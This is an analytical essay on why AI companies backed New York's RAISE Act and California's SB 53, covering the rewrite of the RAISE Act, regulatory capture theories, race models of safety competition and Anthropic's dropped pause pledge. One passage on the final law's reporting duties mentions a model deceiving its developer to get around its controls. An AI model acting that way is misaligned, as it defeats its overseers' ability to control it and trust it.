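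In October 2025, insiders told Transformer that they did not expect Hochul to veto the bill but worried that she would weaken it. She received it on 9 December and sent it back to the sponsors the same day with the entire text crossed out. She proposed replacing it with wording almost identical to California's SB 53. AI companies and startups had been urging her to bring the bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*.

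MultiState wrote that Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused. This put the sponsors in much the same position as the firm in the example. They preferred the June text, but holding out for it could have left them with no law.

They bargained for ten days, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December in return for an agreed rewrite. The table compares her opening offer with the June text and the final law. Its description of the offer comes from Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

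| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, as in California | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Safety framework | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Describes the developer's general approach | Must describe in detail how the developer handles the risk |
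| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors' largest gain, which isn't in the table, is the office that the final law creates in the Department of Financial Services, an experienced cybersecurity regulator. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue pay for the office, which can write rules to implement the law and can consider adding new reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's law gives no agency such broad powers. If the office uses these powers, New York's law could become stricter without another vote.

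Even so, the rewrite removed most of what had made the June text preventive. A developer no longer has a legal duty to implement appropriate safeguards or to keep records that would let outsiders repeat its tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Assembly's copy of the amending bill, lets the Attorney General sue for fines but no longer mentions injunctions. Its fines for reporting failures and false statements apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the bill but don't face those fines.

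The amendments narrowed the law in some ways and broadened it in others. The final law no longer covers distilled models, which would have been a way to reach foreign developers such as DeepSeek. It also leaves out companies that spend heavily on training but earn little. Transformer's example was Safe Superintelligence, a startup thought to run large training runs without selling anything. But the final law lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and it requires large developers to provide quarterly summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally.

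The 72-hour reporting deadline is less demanding than it appears. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. San Francisco Public Press (2026) concluded that companies would now mostly report disasters after the fact. An important exception is that a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

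The legislature still had to enact the deal. The Senate passed the amending bill 58–1 on 28 January 2026, and the Assembly followed on 11 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so the June text was apparently in force on paper for eight days.

Legislators could have kept the stronger law by doing nothing, but they would have broken a promise to a governor whose signature they needed on other bills. The 58–1 vote is therefore poor evidence that senators preferred the weaker text. Their votes may reflect the pressure they were under, just as a company's endorsement may.

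### The argument for matching laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act when Hochul signed it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that they did so because they thought having similar laws in two large states was good for AI policy overall. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, still thought a single federal standard would be best but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology industry, had wanted California's wording too. Its statement on the signing (Tech:NYC, 2025) said that alignment would reduce "patchwork policy" and make expectations clearer for companies that operate in several states.

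The June text would have made extra work for developers, because New York and California would have defined catastrophes differently and required different things in a safety framework. A developer would have had to assess the same model against both definitions, and a framework that satisfied one state might have fallen short in the other. Now a developer can largely use the same framework and model report for both states, and Cooley thinks a single compliance programme is feasible. The public may also benefit, because companies are easier to compare if they all report the same things.

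But matching only saves duplicated work, and several of the changes did something else:

- A lower maximum fine saves no compliance work for a company that obeys the law.
- The release ban duplicated nothing in California. Removing it saved developers money because they no longer had to meet the duty.
- A shorter deadline causes little duplication. If two states define an incident in the same way, a company that reports to both within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit.

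Matching California's law therefore explains the shared definitions and documents much better than it explains the smaller fines or the removal of the release ban. The final law is evidence for this, because both companies supported it even though it kept the shorter deadline and added ownership disclosures and fees that California doesn't have.

The argument also doesn't determine which state should change its text. California could have adopted New York's. In practice, SB 53 was already law and would take effect on 1 January 2026, so it was natural to ask New York to match it. But if every later state has to match the first, none can pass a stricter law. Bores thought some in the industry wanted this, and he told City & State that the final act proved SB 53 was "merely a first step".

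Accommodation is also cheaper when the amended bill matches a law the company already follows. Suppose the firm in the example already complies with California's law, so a matching law in New York would cost it an extra 5 instead of 30. Supporting that law has an expected cost of 4.5, so even a 5% chance of the original bill passing would justify supporting the amended one. A company could honestly say that it liked the amended bill because it matched California's law, and still be settling for the mildest law it could get.

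### The sponsors' account

The sponsors said on the day of the signing that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Gounardes later told San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. He said Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view on that."

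Although Gounardes had reason to blame outsiders for concessions he had accepted, other reporting supports part of his account. The industry had asked for California's wording, and Hochul's first offer used it. Donations alone don't explain why she took one side, because both opponents and supporters of the bill had held fundraisers for her, according to Dayen.

Hochul had her own reasons. She wrote in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which was a fair criticism of the release ban. She also wanted a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states while the federal government failed to act. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws the week before, and she may have thought that two similar laws would be easier to defend.

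But her complaint about specificity doesn't explain the whole rewrite. The legislature could have fixed the vagueness by defining an unreasonable risk or letting the new office define it, and the $10 million fine was already specific.

The sponsors' account and the companies' stated reason can both be true. Hochul may have changed the bill because of industry pressure, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have liked the result because it lowered compliance costs. The sponsors mainly blamed venture capitalists and lobbying groups, and Axios did not name the AI companies that wanted the bill to follow SB 53, so these accounts are not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic asked Hochul to drop the release ban.

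### Which company the explanation fits

New York met the conditions for accommodation. The legislature had passed a strict bill, few people expected a veto, and the version Hochul proposed would cost much less to obey. But OpenAI and Anthropic announced their support after she and the sponsors had reached a deal, when an endorsement could hardly change the outcome. What they told her office during the autumn would be much better evidence of their aims.

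OpenAI's record still fits this explanation well. In 2024 it called for federal rules instead of SB 1047. In 2025 it supported a state law on the same subject, though it still preferred a federal one. Its options had changed by then, because California already had a law and New York was about to get one. OpenAI may also have decided that states can reasonably set disclosure rules, but it didn't make that argument in its statement on the RAISE Act.

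The explanation fits Anthropic less well. In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic volunteered for shared liability, which a company that only wanted the mildest possible law had no obvious reason to do. Anthropic may have offered this in exchange for removing the enforcement powers it disliked more. But it also wrote that private incentives were inadequate, and a company that wanted legislators to do nothing would have little reason to tell them that.

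## The view that company support is regulatory capture

People who call a company's support for an AI law "regulatory capture" usually make one of two claims. The watering-down claim is that the industry persuaded legislators to remove the parts of a bill that would have protected the public, then endorsed what was left. The entry-barrier claim is that large developers want strict rules because smaller rivals would struggle to comply with them.

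A company that wants to weaken a bill asks for fewer duties and a narrower scope, whereas a company that wants the bill to keep out competitors asks legislators to keep the duties and apply them to more of its rivals. A company can do both with the same bill by asking legislators to keep the duties that are cheap for it and cut the expensive ones, so a critic needs to say which clause the company wanted and why.

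### Theories of capture

The classic statement of the entry-barrier claim is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler. He concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Governments have powers that companies lack, such as taxing people or forbidding newcomers to enter a trade. Stigler argued that industries seek the benefit of these powers and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money.

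Dickinson, a law professor who opposes most technology-specific legislation, expects large technology companies to shape regulation in their own favour. This is because each company gains a lot from a favourable rule and can afford to lobby for it, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why a company might support a rule that also costs it money. A company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by more, because the rivals then have to charge more or sell less. The company doesn't need to drive anyone out of business. So its willingness to bear the cost of a rule doesn't prove that it is acting against its own interest.

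Bruce Yandle, another economist, described the politics of such rules in a 1983 article about "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers benefited from the same bans, which closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists' reasons. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who fear AI as the Baptists and AI executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers.

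A law can draw support from both "bootleggers", who would profit from it, and "Baptists", who believe it serves the public, without anyone lying. One company can employ both. A law that bootleggers support may still be good if the Baptists are right about it.

### A standard of proof

Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 interview study, that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" in Stigler's sense. Scholars now also use the term when industry has made rules too weak, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

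Carpenter and David Moss thought that people alleged capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book they edited, an accuser has to provide three things:

1. An account of what the public interest requires, clear enough for someone else to dispute.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry sought this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

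By this standard, a company can lobby hard and win without it being regulatory capture, as long as the change it wins is harmless or good. A bad law isn't capture either if legislators made the mistake on their own.

The hardest part of identifying regulatory capture is often determining what the public interest requires. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and legal certainty. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, so it is a reasonable starting point for judging a safety bill, but someone who cares more about innovation could consider deleting a safety requirement an improvement.

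### How a fixed cost becomes a barrier

Suppose a law makes every frontier developer spend $5 million a year on lawyers, auditors and reports. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, which is 80 times the share that a company with $40 billion would spend (0.0125%). A startup with $10 million in revenue would have to spend half of it.

The largest company could gain more from the law than it loses. If it makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, $10 million in extra sales would cover the cost. That is only 0.025% of its revenue, and it might gain that much if the law drove a few customers away from smaller rivals.

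The conservative opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) applies the regulatory capture argument to audits. It says large companies can easily absorb the cost of audits and startups can't, whereas the cost of liability grows with what a product does.

The mechanism is real, but how much it matters depends on a rival's other costs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found that the market for the most capable models already tended towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training is expensive, and talent, data and computing power are scarce. A developer about to spend $1 billion on training a model would barely notice another $5 million in compliance costs. Greater market concentration after a law passes is therefore weak evidence that the law caused it.

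Delay could be a bigger barrier for new companies than compliance costs. If a regulator had to approve every model before release, an established company could keep selling its older models while it waited, but a newcomer whose only model was under review would earn nothing. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't create this barrier because they require developers to publish information but don't require approval before release.

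### What policy experts told researchers

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with people who worked or had worked in Congress, five with academics and researchers, six with people from US civil society, and four with people from European and British think tanks. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

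| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping university research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
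| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying official work, such as the setting of standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending policymakers more material than they can assess | 1 |

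These are experts' opinions about which channels matter, so they don't measure how often companies use each one or whether it works.

Agenda-setting is the most relevant channel of capture here. Some interviewees worried that companies could set the terms of regulation by publishing their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. California and New York later passed laws that require large developers to publish such frameworks, as those interviewees would have predicted. But Wei and colleagues point out that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful, and legislators may copy an industry practice because it is a good one.

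The interviews support the watering-down claim much more than the entry-barrier claim. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies weren't trying to build barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason is out of date. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion. The other doubter, an economist, said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant to companies facing "billion-dollar training runs", which is at least as true now.

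A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 partly fits this motive, since the company said the bill would formalise its existing practices. But Anthropic also said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. If so, the law did little to raise those rivals' costs.

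Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place before any of the main bills had reached a governor, so they are better evidence of how influence works than of what happened to those bills.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger and more recent study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, has a similar limit. They identified 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles, and they call capture an emergency. But they also write that their study does not measure the extent of capture, and a count of mechanisms can't show whether any particular rule became worse.

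### Safety research as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that a company can weaken regulation without asking for any particular provision to be deleted. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company might avoid privacy law by training on synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, and arguing that the law doesn't cover such data. Companies usually try to change laws by lobbying, but Yew and Judge think safety research can serve the same purpose.

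Their most relevant example is model testing. Developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Yew and Judge argue that companies present these tests as rigorous when they want people to trust such promises, but describe the science as "nascent" when legislators propose binding rules. Further research, they say, then makes the voluntary promises more credible without ever making the science seem mature enough for legislation. They cite Anthropic's response to SB 1047, which said the science's immaturity was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

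The companies' two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because a developer can replace a poor test within weeks, whereas a statute might require it for years. But the argument becomes self-serving if developers alone decide when the science is mature. Anthropic at least suggested a timeframe, writing in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years.

Yew and Judge describe a way for companies to influence the law, which is relevant to Carpenter and Moss's third requirement. They do not argue that safety techniques are necessarily ineffective. Someone would still need to show that the public would have been better off with the binding rule.

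### The accusations against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. He was replying to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

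Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies below the revenue threshold, and that damaging startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

The exemption is the stronger of these arguments. Anthropic benefits when startups build products on its models, but a startup that trains its own frontier model is a competitor. The exemption also helped Anthropic's reputation. Amodei said of SB 53, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition," quoted in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

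Not every investor agreed with Sacks. Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic wanted rules only it could easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and open models.

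Amodei answered that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, or applied only to the most advanced models. Sacks replied that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that license American drivers, would create long queues for model approval.

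Kahn, who covers AI for *Fortune*, sided mostly with Amodei. He accepted that large companies find compliance easier, but pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that all regulation destroys competition. It is less useful for judging an approval process for frontier models, because restaurants are much cheaper to start and don't compete to release a new product first.

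In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Sacks accused him of trying to form a cartel and said that METR, a possible evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall supported this by tracing funding links between Anthropic's investors and safety groups. Such links are a good reason to require independent evaluators, but they don't show that METR has favoured Anthropic. Yew and Judge have a similar worry about evaluators in general and compare them with the credit rating agencies that depended on banks for income.

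Around 30 November, Amodei followed this with five principles for legislation, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). In a post quoted there, he said they included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. If the limit applied only to the leading companies, others could catch up, whereas a limit on everyone's rate of progress could keep the leaders ahead.

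Other critics accused Anthropic of asking for too little. After someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company was circulating in September 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, argued that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to become law, but thezvi objected that circulating a bill means asking for it.

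The accusers also have interests. Investors such as Sacks and Baker may own stakes in companies that new rules would burden, and Wei and colleagues question whether companies are sincere when they make accusations of capture that seem to benefit themselves. These interests are a reason to check the accusers' claims against the texts of bills, but not to dismiss the claims.

### Testing the entry-barrier claim

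Exemptions for small companies are strong evidence against the version of this claim that Sacks made in 2025. In the example above, a $500 million threshold would reduce the startup's compliance cost from half its revenue to nothing. Anthropic also asked legislators to let an agency exempt more companies from SB 1047 by raising the size threshold, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The trade associations' letter on SB 53 fits the theory better, because they complained that the bill spared small developers of powerful models, but Anthropic was supporting the bill by then.

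An exemption for startups doesn't rule out regulatory capture, though. Salop and Scheffman's theory is about rivals for a company's customers, and Anthropic's closest rivals are mostly large companies. A fixed cost of $5 million gives a company with $40 billion in revenue no advantage over another of the same size. A rule would hurt a large rival only if that rival's way of doing business made the rule harder to follow. For example, a developer that lets anyone download its models couldn't comply with a requirement to be able to shut down every copy. Developers of open models saw SB 1047 as this kind of threat. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for these developers, according to Yew and Judge.

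Thresholds can also stop protecting small companies over time. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed definition of a frontier model will cover more and more models as the technology advances, and eventually smaller companies that can't afford to comply. This is a serious problem for thresholds based on computing power alone. A revenue threshold protects small companies for longer, because the duties apply only once a company earns enough money.

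The entry-barrier claim would be refuted for a company if it kept supporting exemptions while the exempt companies took its customers, or if it backed duties that cost a larger share of its revenue than of its rivals'. Anthropic's 2024 offer to share liability for catastrophes is modest evidence against the claim. Liability is the kind of burden that Townhall says would cost Anthropic and that Amodei's September essay left out. The claim would be supported if a company wrote to legislators asking them to lower a threshold or to add a duty that only open developers would struggle to meet.

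### Testing the watering-down claim

The watering-down claim has better evidence, because companies asked for deletions and legislators made many of them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how large parts of the industry fought even the narrow requirements of SB 1047. But a deletion that follows a request shows only influence, which is not enough to establish capture. The table applies Carpenter and Moss's standard to four provisions. Its last column is a judgement that others could dispute.

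| Provision | What companies asked for | Outcome | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: uniform prices for AI models and computing power | Anthropic asked legislators to delete the rule | Deleted | None, since the rule did nothing to prevent catastrophes |
| SB 1047: protection for employees who report an unreasonable risk | Anthropic asked for narrower protection | Kept | None, since the request failed |
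| SB 1047: fines for violations that cause no harm | Anthropic asked for limits on them | Legislators cut them further than Anthropic had asked | Some, but the request explains only part of the cut |
| RAISE Act: ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | AI companies and startups asked for a bill closer to California's, which had no such ban | Deleted | The most, but Governor Hochul had her own objections |

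The removal of the RAISE Act's release ban comes closest to meeting the standard for regulatory capture. The ban was meant to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, the final law has nothing equivalent, and the industry had lobbied for California's approach. But the case for capture still lacks evidence that such a vaguely worded ban would have worked and that lobbying changed Hochul's decision.

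Evidence that the deleted provision would have prevented little or no harm would refute the watering-down claim about it. For example, experts with no financial interest in the outcome might have advised against the provision, or developers might have voluntarily kept doing what it required. Records could also show that legislators had decided to delete it before any company asked.

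## The view that shared rules ease competitive pressure

A company that won't slow down alone may still want a law that slows everyone. Safety testing takes time and staff, and a rival that skips it can release its model first. A developer that wants to test thoroughly without losing customers therefore has a reason to want a law that makes its rivals test too, even though the law also binds the developer. The developer can have this reason without wanting to hurt its competitors or fearing a harsher bill.

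### How a race erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

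Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But if there are *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when

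*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams go back to total safety.

The model assumes that one winner takes everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that teams choose only once. A real developer releases many AI systems and can lose customers after a bad one. The model is therefore better evidence that competition reduces safety than of how large the reduction is.

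Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, relied on weaker assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They allowed for a race with no finish line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead, but still assumed at least a moderate advantage to moving first. They acknowledged that this may be false, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. To study a bad case, they also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they didn't believe this.

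Some proponents of this view compare AI developers with drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early but don't compete by skipping safety tests. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make safety failures expensive for drug companies. On this account, AI developers are under more pressure to cut corners because these forces are weaker in their industry.

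### A game with two firms

A hypothetical example shows what a law has to do to change this. Two firms each decide whether to test a model fully or skip the tests, and the numbers are each firm's gain.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 6 each | Firm 2, rival 8 |
| Firm skips | Firm 8, rival 2 | 4 each |

A firm does better by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, the firm gets 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If the rival skips, the firm gets 4 by skipping and 2 by testing. Both firms therefore skip and get 4 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would each get if both tested.

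Suppose a law penalises skipping. Its effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| Expected penalty | Skip or test, if the rival tests | Skip or test, if the rival skips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 or 6 | 4 or 2 | Both skip and get 4 |
| 1 | 7 or 6 | 3 or 2 | Both skip and get 3 |
| 3 | 5 or 6 | 1 or 2 | Both test and get 6 |

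Any expected penalty above 2 makes testing the better choice. With a penalty of 3, both firms test, neither pays anything, and each gains 2 compared with having no law. If legislators amend the penalty down to 1, both firms still skip testing, and they are slightly worse off than without a law because they sometimes pay the penalty.

Legislators can also weaken the law without changing the fine. A fine of 6 with a one in two chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 3. If legislators drop the audits and the chance of detection falls to one in six, the expected penalty falls to 1.

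A firm's response to cuts in a bill's penalty can help show whether it wants shared rules or is settling for the mildest law. A firm settling for the mildest law likes the bill more with each cut, while one that wants shared rules should object once the penalty is too small to make its rivals comply. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the annual rate of $65 billion that Bloomberg reported, so the fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the gain from an earlier launch. A violation could also bring bad publicity and drive away customers, but only if somebody finds out about it.

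### Restraint without penalties

A law with a small fine could still help by giving companies a reason to trust each other. In the game above, trust doesn't help, because a firm does better by skipping tests even if its rival is certain to test. But suppose customers buy more AI when the whole industry is safe, so that each firm gets 9 if both test. Then a firm does best by copying its rival, so it should test if it thinks the chance that the rival will test is above two-thirds.

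In this version of the view, a law that only required firms to disclose their testing might be enough to ease competitive pressure, because disclosure builds trust. Askell and colleagues thought trust was one of five factors that would make cooperation easier. The others are larger gains when everyone cooperates, smaller losses for a company that cooperates alone, smaller gains from exploiting others' caution, and larger losses when nobody cooperates. Fines mostly reduce the gains from exploiting others' caution.

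Whether companies can restrain themselves also depends on how much danger they see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that keep adjusting how fast they develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When this risk is low, the firms always race. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. Because firms in the model care about a disaster only for the profits they would lose, they might race at a level of risk the public would find unacceptable.

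The two race models differ on whether openness helps. In the 2013 model, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50% to about 67% once each team learns its own capability, and stays there if the teams also learn each other's. But Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. The results seem to differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information to decide when cutting corners is worthwhile but can't respond to a rival that cheats. Companies that release several AI models a year can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to disclosure laws.

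By this reasoning, the most useful disclosures would be to rivals, about models that a company is using internally but hasn't released. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of the catastrophic risks from such models. They send these summaries to the state in confidence, which may help the state but can't directly reassure competitors.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much a common rule would slow AI development by modelling the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, but a common limit on research would extend it to 69 months. If only one developer slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only partially, and much of the benefit is lost.

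Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and several of them, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His comparison between kinds of rules is more useful. If every developer had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Under the common limit on research, it would fall to about 4%. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act limits how fast anyone develops AI, so in this model most of the race would continue even if every developer complied fully.

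### The argument from a level field

Technology companies made this kind of argument before frontier AI bills existed. In 2018, Microsoft asked for facial recognition regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks. Askell and colleagues describe how a company might want to prevent misuse of its product but find that the safeguards cost more than they earn if nobody has to pay for the harm.

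Anthropic applied the argument to disclosure when it endorsed SB 53. It wrote that developers could still compete under the bill, but on "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Dario Amodei made the same case in a January 2026 essay, writing that the right place to start was legislation requiring every frontier AI company to follow transparency practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

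One objection is that a law like SB 53 changes nothing. Anthropic itself said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. If all the large companies publish safety frameworks anyway, requiring them to do so doesn't add any safety. It does let them look responsible, and perhaps gives them an argument against stricter rules.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it stops companies from backsliding. Companies may publish their risk assessments today because doing so is easy and earns goodwill. If competition gets tougher, or a model produces embarrassing test results, they will have more to gain from staying silent. A law that seems redundant now could start to matter then. This is a good argument for the duties the law spells out, such as publishing a framework and reporting serious incidents. But the law mostly leaves the content of the framework to the developer,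 so a company can keep publishing one while promising less in it.

The rules aren't fully shared either, because the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act allow a well-funded rival that sells nothing to avoid the laws' main duties. Anthropic's support for these exemptions suggests it wasn't very worried about losing a race to such companies.

Anthropic's record on enforcement only partly supports this view. Its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 fits, since a company that wants its rivals bound would ask the state to enforce safety frameworks and would accept shared liability. Its endorsement of SB 53, just after legislators had removed the audits and cut the maximum fine, is harder to explain, unless Anthropic thought disclosure would work without audits and with a smaller fine.

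### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic voluntarily committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing and releasing a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "a collective action problem" as the reason: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

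The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This applies only while it believes its lead is significant.
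- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own models if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The second promise is the strategy of a firm in the trust version of the game, which tests when it expects its rival to test. The promise's weakness is that Anthropic has to know what its rivals are doing, and the company admits that it often won't have enough information. This gives Anthropic a good reason to want laws that make other developers disclose their precautions.

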